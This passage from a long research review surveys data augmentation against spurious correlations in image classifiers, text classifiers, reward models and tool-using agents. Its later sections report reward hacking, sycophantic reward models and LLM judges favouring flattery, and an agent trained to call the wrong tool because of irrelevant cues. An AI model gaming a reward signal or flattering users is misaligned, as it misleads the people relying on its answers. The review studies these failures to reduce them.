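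The method reached 92.5% on Waterbirds and 81.7% on MetaShift. Removing the feature-matching stage lowered the Waterbirds score to 89.6%, and removing the equal-weight start lowered it to 87.7%. Training all layers at the same speed, instead of changing the early ones slowly, lowered it the most, to 85.8%.

But GroupDRO scores 91.6% without generated images in the same comparison, so the images add at most about a point on Waterbirds. GroupDRO scores only 67.1% on MetaShift, which is much better evidence that the images help. Yadav and colleagues also list DDB at 88.4% on Waterbirds, well below its published 93.0%, which is another reason to doubt that figure. They didn't test CelebA, where replacing the background would leave the link between sex and hair colour intact.

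### An artificial bias in chest X-rays

The generators in these experiments had already learned from huge collections of other images. Ibrahim, Evans and Kamnitsas (2026), in *To do(x) or not to do(x)*, trained theirs on the biased data itself. They used chest X-rays from CheXpert to detect pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs. They selected X-rays so that a share *b* of the men were healthy and the same share of the women were ill.

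They generated one scan for every real scan, reversing the proportions of healthy and sick people within each sex. A share *b* of the real men and 1 − *b* of the generated men were healthy, so half of all the men were healthy. The same was true of the women, so sex no longer predicted the disease.

They generated the scans in two ways. To make a counterfactual, they encoded a real patient's scan, changed the disease or another variable, and decoded the result. For free sampling, they started from a random code, so the scan doesn't belong to any real patient. The table gives the area under the ROC curve on unbiased test scans, as a percentage (chance is 50). It shows the version of each method that uses a causal model of age, effusion and lung volume.

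| Bias *b* | Scans with labels | No augmentation | Free sampling | Counterfactuals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (none) | All | 91.4 | 91.8 | 91.6 |
| 80% | All | 86.4 | 87.3 | 87.6 |
| 90% | All | 85.1 | 83.5 | 85.0 |
| 95% | All | 81.8 | 83.1 | 84.3 |
| 100% | All | 50.3 | 51.8 | 52.7 |
| 50% (none) | 1% | 78.3 | 87.2 | 83.7 |
| 95% | 1% | 72.8 | 76.2 | 74.7 |

At 95% bias, counterfactuals recovered 2.5 of the 9.6 points lost to the bias, about a quarter. The generated scans balanced the numbers but weren't as good as real ones. At 90% bias, neither method in the table helped.

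With few labels, free sampling did better. Ibrahim and colleagues attribute this to a trade-off between realism and variety. Counterfactuals looked more like real scans but were less varied than freely sampled ones, because they were based on the few labelled patients. The largest improvement, from 78.3 to 87.2, came when sex and disease were unrelated. Much of the benefit with few labels therefore comes from having more training data.

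Generating images hardly helped when sex and disease were perfectly correlated in the training data. Every man was healthy and every woman was ill, so the generator could not learn which differences between their scans came from the disease.

### Does the generator bring its own bias?

Generators can fill such a gap if they have learned about the missing subgroup from other data. Basu and colleagues tested datasets in which 99.9% of the pictures fit the bias. They fine-tuned copies of Stable Diffusion on clusters of similar pictures from the common subgroups, then used the copies to generate pictures of the rare ones. For example, they generated blond men with a copy fine-tuned on blond women, and Stable Diffusion's original training data presumably included many blond men. Their method reached a worst-group accuracy of 84.2% on Waterbirds and 81.8% on CelebA, compared with 23.5% and 27.2%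 for GroupDRO.

The same procedure failed on UTKFace, a set of face images where the task is to recognise sex and the spurious feature is age. When the researchers prompted copies of Stable Diffusion fine-tuned on boys to generate girls, some of the images still showed boys, because fine-tuning on biased data had passed the bias on. Worst-group accuracy was 60.5%, compared with 67.8% using Stable Diffusion without fine-tuning.

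A generator can also strengthen a bias that nobody meant to change. When one version of the chest X-ray method changed one variable, it updated the others according to their correlations. Since effusion is more common in older patients, making a patient healthy also tended to make them younger, which strengthened the link between age and disease. The causal version avoided this by letting age affect disease but not the reverse. This requires knowing the direction of cause and effect. In a test on coloured digits, reversing the assumed direction removed the causal version's advantage.

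Qraitem, Saenko and Plummer (2023) point out in *From Fake to Real* that generated pictures can create a new spurious feature even when they balance the dataset perfectly. Suppose engineers add 450 generated cows on sand and 450 generated camels on grass to the 1,000 real photographs from the earlier example. All four subgroups now have 475 pictures, and the background no longer predicts the animal. But 95% of the real photographs with sand still show camels, while all the generated pictures with sand show cows. A network that can spot generated pictures could predict the animal from the background, using the old rule for real photographs and the opposite rule for generated ones. It would get 950 + 900 of the 1,900 pictures right, or 97.4%, without looking at the animal, and would be as biased as before on new photographs.

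Qraitem and colleagues prove that no choice of added pictures can rule this out. If *Y* is the label, *B* the spurious feature and *G* whether a picture is real or generated, then for every augmented dataset

$$P(Y \mid B, G) \neq P(Y)$$

The reason is that adding generated pictures leaves the correlation among the real ones unchanged. The theorem shows that the new rule is available but does not show that networks learn it. However, heat maps suggested that networks trained on mixed pictures used generation errors, such as a dog with three toes instead of four.

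Their remedy is to train on balanced generated pictures first and then on real ones, without mixing the two. On a dataset of dogs and birds, worst-group accuracy was 30.6% without generated pictures, 59.5% when they were mixed in to balance the subgroups, and 72.6% with separate stages. Training on real data in the second stage can bring the old bias back, so Basu and colleagues retrain only the last layer at that point. On CelebA, they got 84.1% with separate stages and 48.3% with mixing, using the same generated pictures in both cases. The mixing result is close to the 49.8% that SAGE got from mixing alone.

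DDB mixes real and edited pictures and still does well on CelebA, so mixing doesn't always fail. Perhaps it helps that most of each edited picture is real.

Training in separate stages doesn't correct for a generator whose pictures don't match their prompts. If half the pictures meant to show "waterbirds on land" show them in water, the set is partly biased even though its prompts are balanced. On another set of celebrity faces, Qraitem and colleagues got 82.3% after pretraining on balanced generated pictures, but only 69.6% when those pictures had the same bias as the real data.

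### Generated against real, in equal numbers

Recent studies comparing generated images with similar amounts of real ones give mixed results, and most measure ordinary accuracy rather than bias. *Diagnosing Diversity Collapse and Validating Mask-Conditioned Diffusion for Labeled Microtubule Microscopy* (2026) reports that a network for outlining microtubules, thin filaments inside cells, scored 0.67 on real images after training on generated ones and 0.66 after training on real ones. In *Generating Synthetic Human Blastocyst Images for In-Vitro Fertilization Blastocyst Grading* (2025), by contrast, replacing real embryo images with generated ones lowered accuracy, and the drop was statistically significant for every model once more than 60% had been replaced. *The effects of using created synthetic images in computer vision training* (2025) likewise finds that large vision models gain much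 more from extra real images than from extra generated ones.

Synthetic images worked better than studio photographs for training a model to recognise individual paintings in *SynGallery* (2026). The model scored 73.5 when trained on 12,403 computer-made gallery scenes and 67.2 when trained on the same number of studio photographs. But the scenes contained photographs of the real paintings, shown from new angles, so the content that determined the label was real.

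Luo and colleagues made the closest comparison of worst-group accuracy, retraining a standard network's last layer on balanced sets of either real or generated pictures. On Waterbirds, accuracy was 89.7% with 532 real pictures, 88.6% with 468 generated ones and 85.9% with 624 generated ones. On MetaShift, it was 69.5% with 68 real pictures and 68.5% with 88 generated ones. Generated pictures were thus slightly worse, one for one, but close enough to be useful where real ones don't exist. The CelebA result is weak evidence about whether generated pictures are better, because the researchers left out the repeated sampling and regularisation that DFR normally uses. They got 79.5% with 752 generated pictures and 62.8% with 728 real ones, but DFR's published score with real pictures is 88.3%.

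## Does editing sentences make text classifiers more robust?

A single sentence in a film review can convey both the film's genre and the reviewer's verdict, so the genre can't simply be cut out and replaced like the background of an image. Kaushik and colleagues instead had crowd workers reverse the verdict with as few changes as possible. They call the combined set of original and edited reviews counterfactually augmented data. In the original reviews, "romantic" predicted a positive rating and "horror" a negative one, but neither did in the combined set.

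Researchers fine-tuned BERT, a pretrained language model, on two versions of a training set of 3,400 IMDb film reviews. One version contained only ordinary reviews, while half the reviews in the other were edited copies.

| Test data | All ordinary | Half edited |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary IMDb reviews | 90.2% | 88.5% |
| Edited IMDb reviews | 86.1% | 95.1% |
| Amazon reviews | 80.0% | 85.1% |
| Twitter posts | 79.3% | 82.9% |
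| Yelp reviews | 85.3% | 89.4% |

Some of the gain on edited reviews may come from learning the editors' habits, since BERT distinguished edited reviews from originals 77.3% of the time. The gains on Amazon, Twitter and Yelp are better evidence of robustness, because nobody had edited those texts.

The researchers also tried the method on natural language inference, in which a model decides whether a premise implies a hypothesis (entailment), rules it out (contradiction) or leaves it open (neutral). Workers edited one sentence in each pair and kept the other. They produced about 6,660 new pairs from about 1,670 in SNLI, a dataset based on photo captions. The whole project, including the film reviews, cost $10,778.

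A model can often predict an SNLI label from the hypothesis alone. After training on 8,300 ordinary pairs, a model given only the hypotheses was right 60.2% of the time. After training on a mix of original and edited pairs with the same total size, it was right 44.0% of the time, much closer to the 34.7% it would get by always choosing the most common label.

### Why partial edits can backfire

Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, give an example of how the method can go wrong. The premise describes a lady standing next to her two children, who are eating a pizza. The hypothesis is that the two children are eating something, which the premise entails. Changing "eating" to "drinking" in the hypothesis makes it a contradiction. Changing "two" to "three" would also make it a contradiction, but if the training data includes only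 the verb edit, "two" appears with both labels and the model can learn to ignore numbers.

Joshi and He analyse this problem in a linear model with unlimited data. The label *y* is +1 or −1. The robust features $x_r$ have the same link with the label everywhere, while the link between the spurious features $x_s$ and the label can change. In the training data, both predict the label:

$$x_r \mid y \sim \mathcal{N}(y\mu_r,\, \sigma_r^2 I), \qquad x_s \mid y \sim \mathcal{N}(y\mu_s,\, \sigma_s^2 I)$$

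Standard training gives weight to both robust and spurious features. An ideal edit reverses the label, moves the robust features to the other class by adding $-2y\mu_r$, and leaves the spurious features $x_s$ unchanged. The spurious features then have the same average for both labels, so their weight falls to zero. This gives the ideal model, which uses all the robust features and no others.

If the robust features have two parts and the editors change only the first, $x_{r1}$, then the second, $x_{r2}$, stays the same while the label reverses, like $x_s$, so its weight also falls to zero. Editing only some of the robust features in text therefore makes the model discard good features, whereas treating only some of the biases in images left spurious ones in use.

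Proposition 1 compares the harm from ignoring $x_{r2}$ after partial editing with the harm from using $x_s$ after no editing. It assumes that the robust and spurious signals are equally strong, with $\lVert\mu_r\rVert = \lVert\mu_s\rVert = 1$ and all noise variances equal to 1. Let *a* be the edited features' share of the squared robust signal, $\lVert\mu_{r1}\rVert^2$. According to the proposition, partial editing is worse than no editing whenever *a* is below about 0.767, so editors could cover three-quarters of the signal and still do harm.

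That threshold appears to be too high. Under the same assumptions, the mean squared difference between each model's output and the ideal model's output is

$$\text{partial edits: } \frac{1-a}{2(1+a)}, \qquad \text{no edits: } \frac{1}{6}$$

and the two are equal at *a* = 0.5. Fan, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Unlock the Potential of Counterfactually-Augmented Data in Out-Of-Distribution Generalization*, compare the angles between each model's weights and the ideal ones, and their formula also gives 0.5 in this case. So editors need to cover about half of the robust signal before editing helps, and less if the spurious signal is stronger.

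Fan and colleagues call the problem "myopia". They expect it to be milder in sentiment analysis, where fewer features determine the label, than in natural language inference. They add two training constraints meant to keep the model using robust features that were not edited, and report gains of 1.0% to 5.9% on unfamiliar data.

### Training on one kind of edit

To test the theory on real sentences, Joshi and He sorted Kaushik and colleagues' SNLI edits by type. They fine-tuned RoBERTa, a model similar to BERT but pretrained on more text, on 700 original pairs and 700 edits of one type. For comparison, they trained it on 1,400 ordinary SNLI pairs. The table shows accuracy on each type of edit, averaged over five runs.

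| Training data | Word swaps | Insertions | Phrase changes | Number words | Negation | Deletions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs | 75.16% | 74.94% | 76.77% | 74.36% | 69.25% | 65.76% |
| Word swaps | 79.70% | 68.61% | 71.46% | 69.90% | 66.00% | 61.76% |
| Insertions | 67.83% | 79.30% | 70.53% | 66.31% | 55.00% | 69.75% |
| Phrase changes | 77.14% | 76.43% | 75.31% | 71.26% | 66.75% | 70.16% |

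Classifiers trained on insertions scored 79.30% on other insertions but only 67.83% on word swaps, compared with 75.16% on word swaps for classifiers trained on ordinary data. Training on word swaps likewise raised scores on word swaps and lowered them everywhere else. Training on phrase changes transferred better, probably because this category is broad enough to include edits that resemble the other types.

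The results on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about short passages, support the theory less well. Training with word swaps raised accuracy on all five types of edit tested, including from 61.00% to 70.75% on number words. Training with negation edits lowered accuracy on only two types, by less than three points. One possible reason is that only 683 of the 9,427 training examples were edits, so the model could still learn other robust features from the rest.

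Joshi and He also directly tested the effect of using more varied edits. They kept the SNLI training set at 1,400 examples and added one type of edit at a time. Accuracy on MultiNLI, which draws its sentences from many kinds of writing, rose as the edits became more varied.

### Edited and ordinary data in equal amounts

Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020), in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, trained RoBERTa on three sets: Kaushik and colleagues' original pairs (about 1,700), those originals plus their edits (about 8,300), and 8,300 ordinary SNLI pairs. On MultiNLI, training on the originals and edits gave better results than training on the originals alone, but no better than training on the same number of ordinary pairs.

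Without the third set, the edits would have looked useful. But they made the training set five times larger, and extra data usually helps whether or not anyone has edited it. Comparing sets of equal size separates the effect of editing from the effect of adding data. It is also a reasonable way to account for the time needed to create the data, because Huang and colleagues cite evidence that editing an example takes about as long as writing a new one.

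They suggest that the edits add less variety per example. The set with edits had 42,500 different four-word sequences, compared with 60,200 in the ordinary set, as expected when each edit repeats most of an existing sentence.

Joshi and He's results fit this explanation. Edited data did better than ordinary data on MultiNLI only when the training set had fewer than about 2,000 examples. Beyond that, ordinary data kept adding new robust features, while the edits mostly repeated the same few types.

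These results don't contradict Kaushik and colleagues' gains on Amazon, Twitter and Yelp, which also came from a comparison of equal-sized sets. Editing seems to work better for sentiment than for inference, as Fan and colleagues' account predicts.

### New biases from the editors

Editors can also strengthen spurious features. An easy way to contradict a sentence is to add "not", and negation in an SNLI hypothesis was already a sign of contradiction. Joshi and He found that an even larger share of hypotheses with negation were contradictions in the edited data. On MultiNLI pairs that contain negation but are not contradictions, models trained on edited data were 55.7% accurate, compared with 63.3% for models trained on the same amount of ordinary data.

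Another test adds the irrelevant phrase "and false is not true" to every hypothesis. Models trained on edited data scored 49.6%, compared with 57.5% for those trained on ordinary data. Huang and colleagues found the same weakness. In their experiment, adding thousands of edited examples to the 1,700 originals lowered the model's score on this test.

The edits also strengthened the link between entailment and hypotheses that share most of their words with the premise. It is unclear whether this harmed the models. On a test where word overlap gives the wrong answer, models trained on edited data and models trained on ordinary data both scored below 10%.

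### Two ways to make edits more varied

If people keep making the same few kinds of edit, one remedy is to suggest other words. *CORE* (Dixit, Paranjape and colleagues, 2022) trained a search model on existing edits to find sentences that resemble an example but have a different label. For film reviews, it searched about 8 million sentences. The method extracts keywords from the results and gives them to GPT-3, a large language model, with instructions to reverse the example's label while changing as little as possible. For a review that calls a film "boring", the search might find a sentence about "spot on awesomeness".

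Dixit and colleagues added 1,700 examples of various kinds to the IMDb training set, and fine-tuned DeBERTa, a newer model than RoBERTa.

| Added examples | IMDb | Tweets | Short film reviews | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.98% | 75.30% | 84.63% | 90.04% |
| Ordinary Amazon film reviews | 91.23% | 69.67% | 73.16% | 84.48% |
| Human edits | 91.30% | 75.77% | 88.19% | 91.31% |
| GPT-3 edits without the search | 91.10% | 75.90% | 88.41% | 92.31% |
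| CORE edits | 91.18% | 78.12% | 90.82% | 92.01% |

CORE did better than human edits on all three unfamiliar datasets. Its lead over extra ordinary reviews is less meaningful, because those reviews came from Amazon instead of IMDb and, for unclear reasons, reduced accuracy on short film reviews by 11 points. More IMDb reviews would have been a better control.

The natural language inference experiment had a better control. The researchers added about 9,500 CORE edits to MultiNLI, which raised accuracy on the word-overlap test from 68.2% to 72.6%. Accuracy was 70.9% with about the same number of new, human-checked examples, and only 64.4% with GPT-3 edits made without the search. On eight of the other nine tests, accuracy with CORE was within a point of accuracy with the new examples. CORE's advantage over good ordinary data is therefore small, but its edits needed no human checking.

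The search did make the edits more varied. GPT-3 used negation in 1,400 of its MultiNLI edits without the search and in 691 with it. Accuracy rose even though about 40% of the CORE edits the researchers checked had the wrong label. For film reviews, the edits made up about 7% of the training set, so less than 3% of the set had a wrong label from CORE.

Sachdeva, Tutek and Gurevych (2023), in *CATFOOD*, gave language models more freedom. They studied question answering where a model selects its answer from the words of a passage. Their method finds a related passage, and a language model writes a new question and answer for it. After filtering, this produced roughly 50,000 to 70,000 new examples. They added these to SQuAD, a standard question-answering dataset, and trained RoBERTa on the combined data.

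On six unfamiliar datasets, the share of exactly correct answers rose by up to 4.2 points on average, compared with 2.9 points for an earlier method that made less varied changes. Variety doesn't fully explain the difference, because Flan-T5-XXL and Flan-UL2 wrote questions with about the same variety, yet their gains were 3.0 and 4.1 points.

The main results also lack the control that Huang and colleagues used. The comparison is with SQuAD alone, so some of the gain may come from having tens of thousands of extra examples. Each new example has a different passage, question and answer, so CATFOOD's success is weak evidence about the effect of small edits.

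### Can newer language models write the edits?

An edit is useful for training only if it changes the correct label. In *Truth or Twist?*, Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) had five Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models edit texts, then asked 90 people to label a sample of the results. The sentiment of film reviews changed in only 42% to 73% of cases, depending on the model and the prompting method. In one failed edit, Llama 3 inserted "stock market" into a news report about a baseball game to change its topic from sport to business.

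Automatic checks were not a reliable substitute for people. Even the judge models that agreed best with the human labels misestimated the share of labels that had changed by an average of 22.78 percentage points. The human labels were imperfect too, since participants agreed with one another only moderately.

The researchers also trained BERT on 500 ordinary examples, with and without edited examples added. On ordinary news articles, accuracy rose from 76.6% to between 77.4% and 88.1%, but the training sets with edits were twice as large. On edited news articles that people had labelled, accuracy fell in all 35 combinations of editing and judging models. It should have risen on these articles if the edits had taught BERT which words determine the topic.

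Newer models still tend to make simple edits. In *Parallel Universes, Parallel Languages* (Wang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), Qwen2.5, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.3 often just added a negation, which frequently failed to change the label, and sometimes returned the text unchanged. The researchers used the edits to train a multilingual version of BERT for natural language inference in six languages. Accuracy rose in English from 72.2% to 73.5–74.6%, but fell in Swahili from 59.0% to 55.2–57.7%. These editors are all much weaker than the best models of late 2026, which may do better.

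Edits can work well when they have a narrower purpose. Román Jaimes (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*, looked for phrases in SNLI hypotheses that revealed the label. "Nobody is", for example, appeared only in contradictions. GPT-5-mini then rewrote the premise so that the same hypothesis had a different label, and two judge models both had to approve the result. Afterwards, each of these phrases appeared equally often with conflicting labels.

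Román Jaimes tested whether a small model, ELECTRA-Small, could classify both the original pair and its edited version correctly. It did so 63.5% of the time before the extra training and 81.0% afterwards. Accuracy on ordinary SNLI pairs fell from 89.4% to 84.1%, but only to 88.4% when the extra training included fresh ordinary pairs in each pass through the data. The amount of data is unlikely to explain the gain, because the model had already trained on all 550,000 SNLI pairs. However, the test edits came from the same procedure as the training edits, so the result doesn't show that the model would handle other kinds of edit.

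### Does the method still help large pretrained models?

Pretraining already provides some of the robustness that edits are meant to add. In Kaushik and colleagues' experiments, a word-counting classifier trained on 1,700 ordinary reviews scored 51.0% on edited ones, no better than guessing, while BERT scored 82.2%. Joshi and He found that SNLI edits barely changed BERT's accuracy on MultiNLI, which was 60.2% with edited data and 59.7% with ordinary data. RoBERTa did clearly worse with edited data, scoring 70.0% compared with 73.8%.

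CORE's gains with DeBERTa show that edits can still help a model with better pretraining. But DeBERTa is small by current standards, and *COFFEQA* (2026) notes that few researchers have used counterfactual edits to fine-tune large language models, apart from work on the preference data used to train reward models.

*Macro* (2026) suggests that edited examples may have little room to improve ordinary accuracy. On two multilingual classification datasets, fine-tuning on the original examples achieved most of the improvement over an untuned model. Adding edits from a model that was only prompted to write them lowered accuracy by 0.8% on one dataset and 2.2% on the other, while edits from a model trained to write them raised accuracy on both. These tests used ordinary examples, so they don't show whether the trained model's edits also reduced reliance on spurious features.

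## Can the method remove biases from reward models and language-model agents?

A reward model scores a language model's answers. To build one, developers show people pairs of answers to the same question, record which answer they prefer, and train a network to give that answer the higher score. If $R(Q, A)$ is the score of answer *A* to question *Q*, the usual training objective models people's preferences as

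$$P(A_1 \text{ preferred to } A_2) = \sigma\big(R(Q, A_1) - R(Q, A_2)\big)$$

where σ converts a difference in scores into a probability. A lead of one point, for example, means a 73% chance that people prefer the first answer. Developers then train the language model to write answers that score highly, a process called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

A reward model can learn spurious features from these preferences, just as an image classifier can from its labels. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,500 training examples from Skywork, a collection of preference data. When only one of the two answers contained a list, people preferred it 65.5% of the time. A reward model can learn to favor flattery in the same way, because human evaluators often prefer an agreeable answer to a correct one (Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy, 2026, *Mitigating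 LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*).

To test whether reward models use such features, Bharadwaj and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite answers to make them longer, more list-like, more technical, more flattering or vaguer. GPT-4o then rewrote each answer again to undo the change. The researchers compared the two rewrites, so both versions contained traces of rewriting. On average, four reward models disagreed with the majority of human judges on 39.4% of the pairs. The added features correlated at +0.36 with the reward models' choices but at −0.12 with people's.

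These reward models preferred flattering answers no more often than people did, so flattery was not their worst problem. But three commercial language models used as judges chose the flattering answer about 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people.

### Why training makes the error worse

A reward model's mistakes matter more than an image classifier's because training pushes the language model toward answers that score highly, including those that score highly for the wrong reasons (reward hacking). A classifier that fails on cows on sand makes that mistake only when it is shown an image of a cow on sand.

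For example, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, trained a language model on maths problems using several reward models, including an earlier design called InfoRM. On familiar problem types, InfoRM picked the better of two solutions 66.1% of the time, compared with 67.9% for a standard reward model. But training with InfoRM lowered the language model's final-answer accuracy from 66.9% to 48.0%, while training with the standard model raised it to 67.8%.

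During training, the true accuracy fell and diverged from the InfoRM score. Part of the drop occurred because the grading program couldn't read many of the language model's answers, which were cut short or lacked the required box around the final answer. Even so, a reward model's accuracy on existing pairs clearly doesn't show how safe it is to train against.

### Penalising biases by name

Bharadwaj and colleagues' remedy is a direct form of targeted augmentation. They took pairs in which neither answer had a particular bias, had GPT-4o add that bias to the rejected answer, and left the preferred answer unchanged. They then trained the reward models further on a mix of these pairs and ordinary ones.

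Disagreement with people fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness, 17.1 for jargon and 3.4 for length, but rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery. Average scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, barely changed.

The increases may have occurred because the added feature is always on the losing answer in the new pairs, so the reward model learns to penalize it instead of ignoring it. Adding frames only to benign skin images would have the same flaw. This kind of penalty helps when a model overrates a feature by a wide margin, but these reward models didn't overrate lists or flattery that much to begin with. The researchers call the result overcorrection.

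### Rewriting one quality at a time

One can list the qualities that should matter instead of the biases. Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) do this with a method called Crome in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*. They started with about 60,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, and used the language model Gemini 2.0 Flash to write the new examples.

For each question, Gemini lists five qualities a good answer needs and describes what would strengthen or weaken each one. It then rewrites the preferred answer to make one quality worse, and the rejected answer to make one quality better, trying to leave everything else unchanged. These are counterfactual edits, like those in Kaushik and colleagues' film reviews. A further prompt checks whether each edit changed only the intended quality.

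Crome also creates tie pairs by attaching two existing answers to an unrelated question. Both answers are now irrelevant, so neither deserves a higher score, however long or well formatted it is.

One of the paper's examples asks for a table showing two potential causes of global warming. Gemini listed accuracy, completeness, clarity, format and conciseness as the relevant qualities. The egg question below is invented, but the answers are from the paper.

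| Kind of pair | Question | First answer | Second answer | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worse accuracy | Causes of global warming | Greenhouse gases trap heat | Greenhouse gases "make the sky brighter" | First is better |
| Better accuracy | Causes of global warming | Names the gases but doesn't explain their effect | Adds that the gases trap heat | Second is better |
| Tie | How long should I boil an egg? | The original table on global warming | The same table with padding and repetition | Equal |

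A filter then removes pairs that an ordinary reward model already handles well. It keeps a tie pair only if that model gives one answer more than a 70% chance of being better. The final training set is about 3.5 times the size of the original.

Write Δ for the difference between two answers' scores. The training loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{\text{preferences}} \log\sigma(\Delta) \;-\; \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_{\text{ties}} \big[\log\sigma(\Delta) + \log\sigma(-\Delta)\big]$$

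where λ, set to 1, is the weight on the ties. (The printed formula has the opposite sign on the second term, which would reward unequal scores.) The loss on a tie pair is lowest, at 0.69, when the scores are equal, and rises to 1.13 when they differ by two points.

Srivastava and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to edit qualities instead of biases. In their idealised model, where each edit leaves the spurious features unchanged, the error in the learned reward grows very slowly with the number of those features. But real edits often change more than the intended quality. Making an answer clearer, for instance, may also make it longer. The tie pairs are meant to correct for this.

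The method may only partly remove a reward model's bias toward length and bullet points, because the model could learn to ignore them in irrelevant answers while still rewarding them in relevant ones. The paper describes the lesson as rewarding bullet points only when the content is relevant.

### What Crome improved

The table shows how often each reward model picked the better answer. All three were based on Gemma-2-9B and took both answers as input together. RRM is an earlier augmentation method that adds answers from other questions, and its training set was about as large as Crome's. The last column shows results on reWordBench, which alters RewardBench examples in ways that mostly preserve their meaning, such as paraphrasing them or adding irrelevant text.

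| Reward model | UltraFeedback (familiar data) | RewardBench | reWordBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 74.6% | 81.2% | 60.0% |
| RRM | 75.2% | 82.5% | 64.7% |
| Crome | 74.0% | 87.8% | 72.7% |

Crome did slightly worse on familiar data but much better on the other two tests. Most of its RewardBench lead over RRM came from safety questions, where its accuracy was 87.1% compared with RRM's 74.7%, and reasoning, where it was 94.4% compared with 87.3%. Crome led by 8.0 points on reWordBench, but it already led by 5.3 points on the unaltered examples. It is therefore more accurate at judging answers in general, and somewhat less sensitive to irrelevant changes.

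The improvement was smaller in a second version of Crome that scores each answer separately. This version beat RRM by 2.0 points on RewardBench but did 3.3 points worse than RRM on the benchmark's hardest chat questions.

In the ablations, every version with tie pairs did better on average than the version with only the quality edits. Ties made with unrelated questions worked best on RewardBench. On reWordBench, the best ties came from rewriting the rejected answer to match the preferred answer's content while keeping the rejected answer's style.

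When Srivastava and colleagues replaced Gemini with the weaker Gemma-3-27B as the rewriting model, Crome's lead over RRM shrank to 2.6 points on RewardBench and 3.2 on reWordBench. They take the remaining lead as evidence that the method does more than pass on the rewriting model's knowledge. That seems right, but at least half of the original lead evidently depended on Gemini.

Crome didn't require anyone to name the targeted biases. But Gemini's list for the global-warming question included format and conciseness, and Gemini made the answer less concise by adding repetition and the opening "Sure, I can definitely help you with that!" The resulting pair of answers trains the reward model directly against padding. Crome lets a language model decide, for each question, when length and formatting matter. This is sensible when the user has asked for a table, but it depends on the language model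 not sharing the bias.

The researchers also used Crome to choose the best of several answers. With 32 answers per question, a GPT-4 judge preferred Crome's choice 44.8% of the time and the standard reward model's choice 21.9% of the time, with ties in the rest. They did not train a language model against Crome's scores, which would give the model far more opportunity to exploit any remaining bias.

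### Changing the representation instead of the data

The paper that tested InfoRM also proposes CausalRM, an alternative that adds no training examples. CausalRM splits the network's internal summary of a question and answer into two parts, one meant to capture the causes of human preference and the other to capture everything else. Only the first part, which has 128 numbers, determines the reward.

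Three further training objectives control what each part contains. A penalty limits how much information the first part can hold. A second small network is trained to predict people's preferences from the other part, which has 512 numbers, while the main network is trained to prevent that prediction. The two parts together must contain enough information to reconstruct the original summary.

None of these objectives distinguishes a cause of preference from a feature that predicts it. If long answers usually win in the training data, length helps predict preferences, so the second network's objective should remove length from the part that the reward ignores. Only the limit on information might then keep length out of the reward. So in principle, CausalRM uses no outside knowledge of which features are spurious, whereas Crome gets some from a language model.

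It nevertheless did well on a planted bias. Yang and colleagues added "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of the preferred answers and 20% of the rejected ones. If they chose independently for each answer, the phrase was on the preferred answer in 94% of the pairs where only one answer had it. At test time, they added it to 30% of both kinds of answer, so it no longer helped predict which answer was preferred.

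| Reward model | Trained and tested without the phrase | Trained and tested with it | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 70.6% | 59.2% | −11.4 |
| GoalRM | 71.1% | 62.2% | −8.9 |
| InfoRM | 70.8% | 66.8% | −4.0 |
| CausalRM | 72.3% | 70.6% | −1.7 |

InfoRM also limits information but doesn't split it, so limiting information may account for much of CausalRM's advantage. The researchers call this a test of sycophancy, but it uses a fixed opening phrase, which is much easier to isolate than agreement with a user's opinion.

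To test for length bias, the researchers grouped correct maths solutions by length and compared the average reward in each group. CausalRM's averages were almost the same, with a standard deviation of 0.03, while the other reward models tended to give longer solutions lower scores. But the researchers didn't edit the solutions to vary their length, so differences between the problems could have affected the comparison.

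The best evidence for CausalRM comes from training a language model with it. The trained model's final-answer accuracy was 74.0% on familiar maths problem types and 89.6% on other maths datasets, compared with 72.5% and 88.5% with GoalRM, the next best. These gains are small compared with CausalRM's 6-point lead over the standard reward model in both cases. Crome and CausalRM used different data and base models, so their results don't show whether editing the data or splitting the representation works better.

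### Agents that use a tool for the wrong reason

An agent can also learn a spurious link between a prompt and an action. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 500 factual questions, for which web search is useful, and 500 maths problems, for which it could run Python code. The reward depended only on whether the final answer was correct.

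In each training run, the researchers added one irrelevant cue to every question of one kind. In some runs, factual questions began with the tag "[REFERENCE]" or a made-up web index number. Cues for maths questions included "[CODE]" and the header of a programming notebook. They then gave the agent the same test questions with and without the cue, and measured how much the cue increased use of the wrong tool.

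After training on factual questions that had the web index number, the agent searched the web on 40.1% of simple maths problems with the number and 0.9% of those without it. Its accuracy was nearly the same, at 83.0% and 84.4%, because it could search needlessly and still give the right answer. Testing accuracy alone would have missed most of the problem.

Code cues on maths problems had little effect on factual questions. The researchers suggest that an agent forms these shortcuts only for a tool it has learned to use well. The agent's accuracy on factual questions rose from about 45% to 75% during training, while its accuracy on the harder maths problems stayed at 45% to 50%. To separate the effect of skill from that of the cues' wording, they swapped the cues between the two kinds of question. Code cues on factual questions increased searches by at most 3.5 points, and search cues on maths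 problems had no meaningful effect. Both the agent's skill and the cue's apparent meaning therefore seem to matter, though the agent learned only one tool well and each condition had only one training run.

Yang and colleagues varied how reliably one cue, an instruction about how to format the final answer, indicated a factual question. This is close to targeted augmentation because it puts the cue on both kinds of question. They did not test whether varying the wording of a cue would help.

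| Share of cued training questions that called for search | Extra searches on harder maths | Extra searches on simple maths |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | +21.7 points | +9.5 points |
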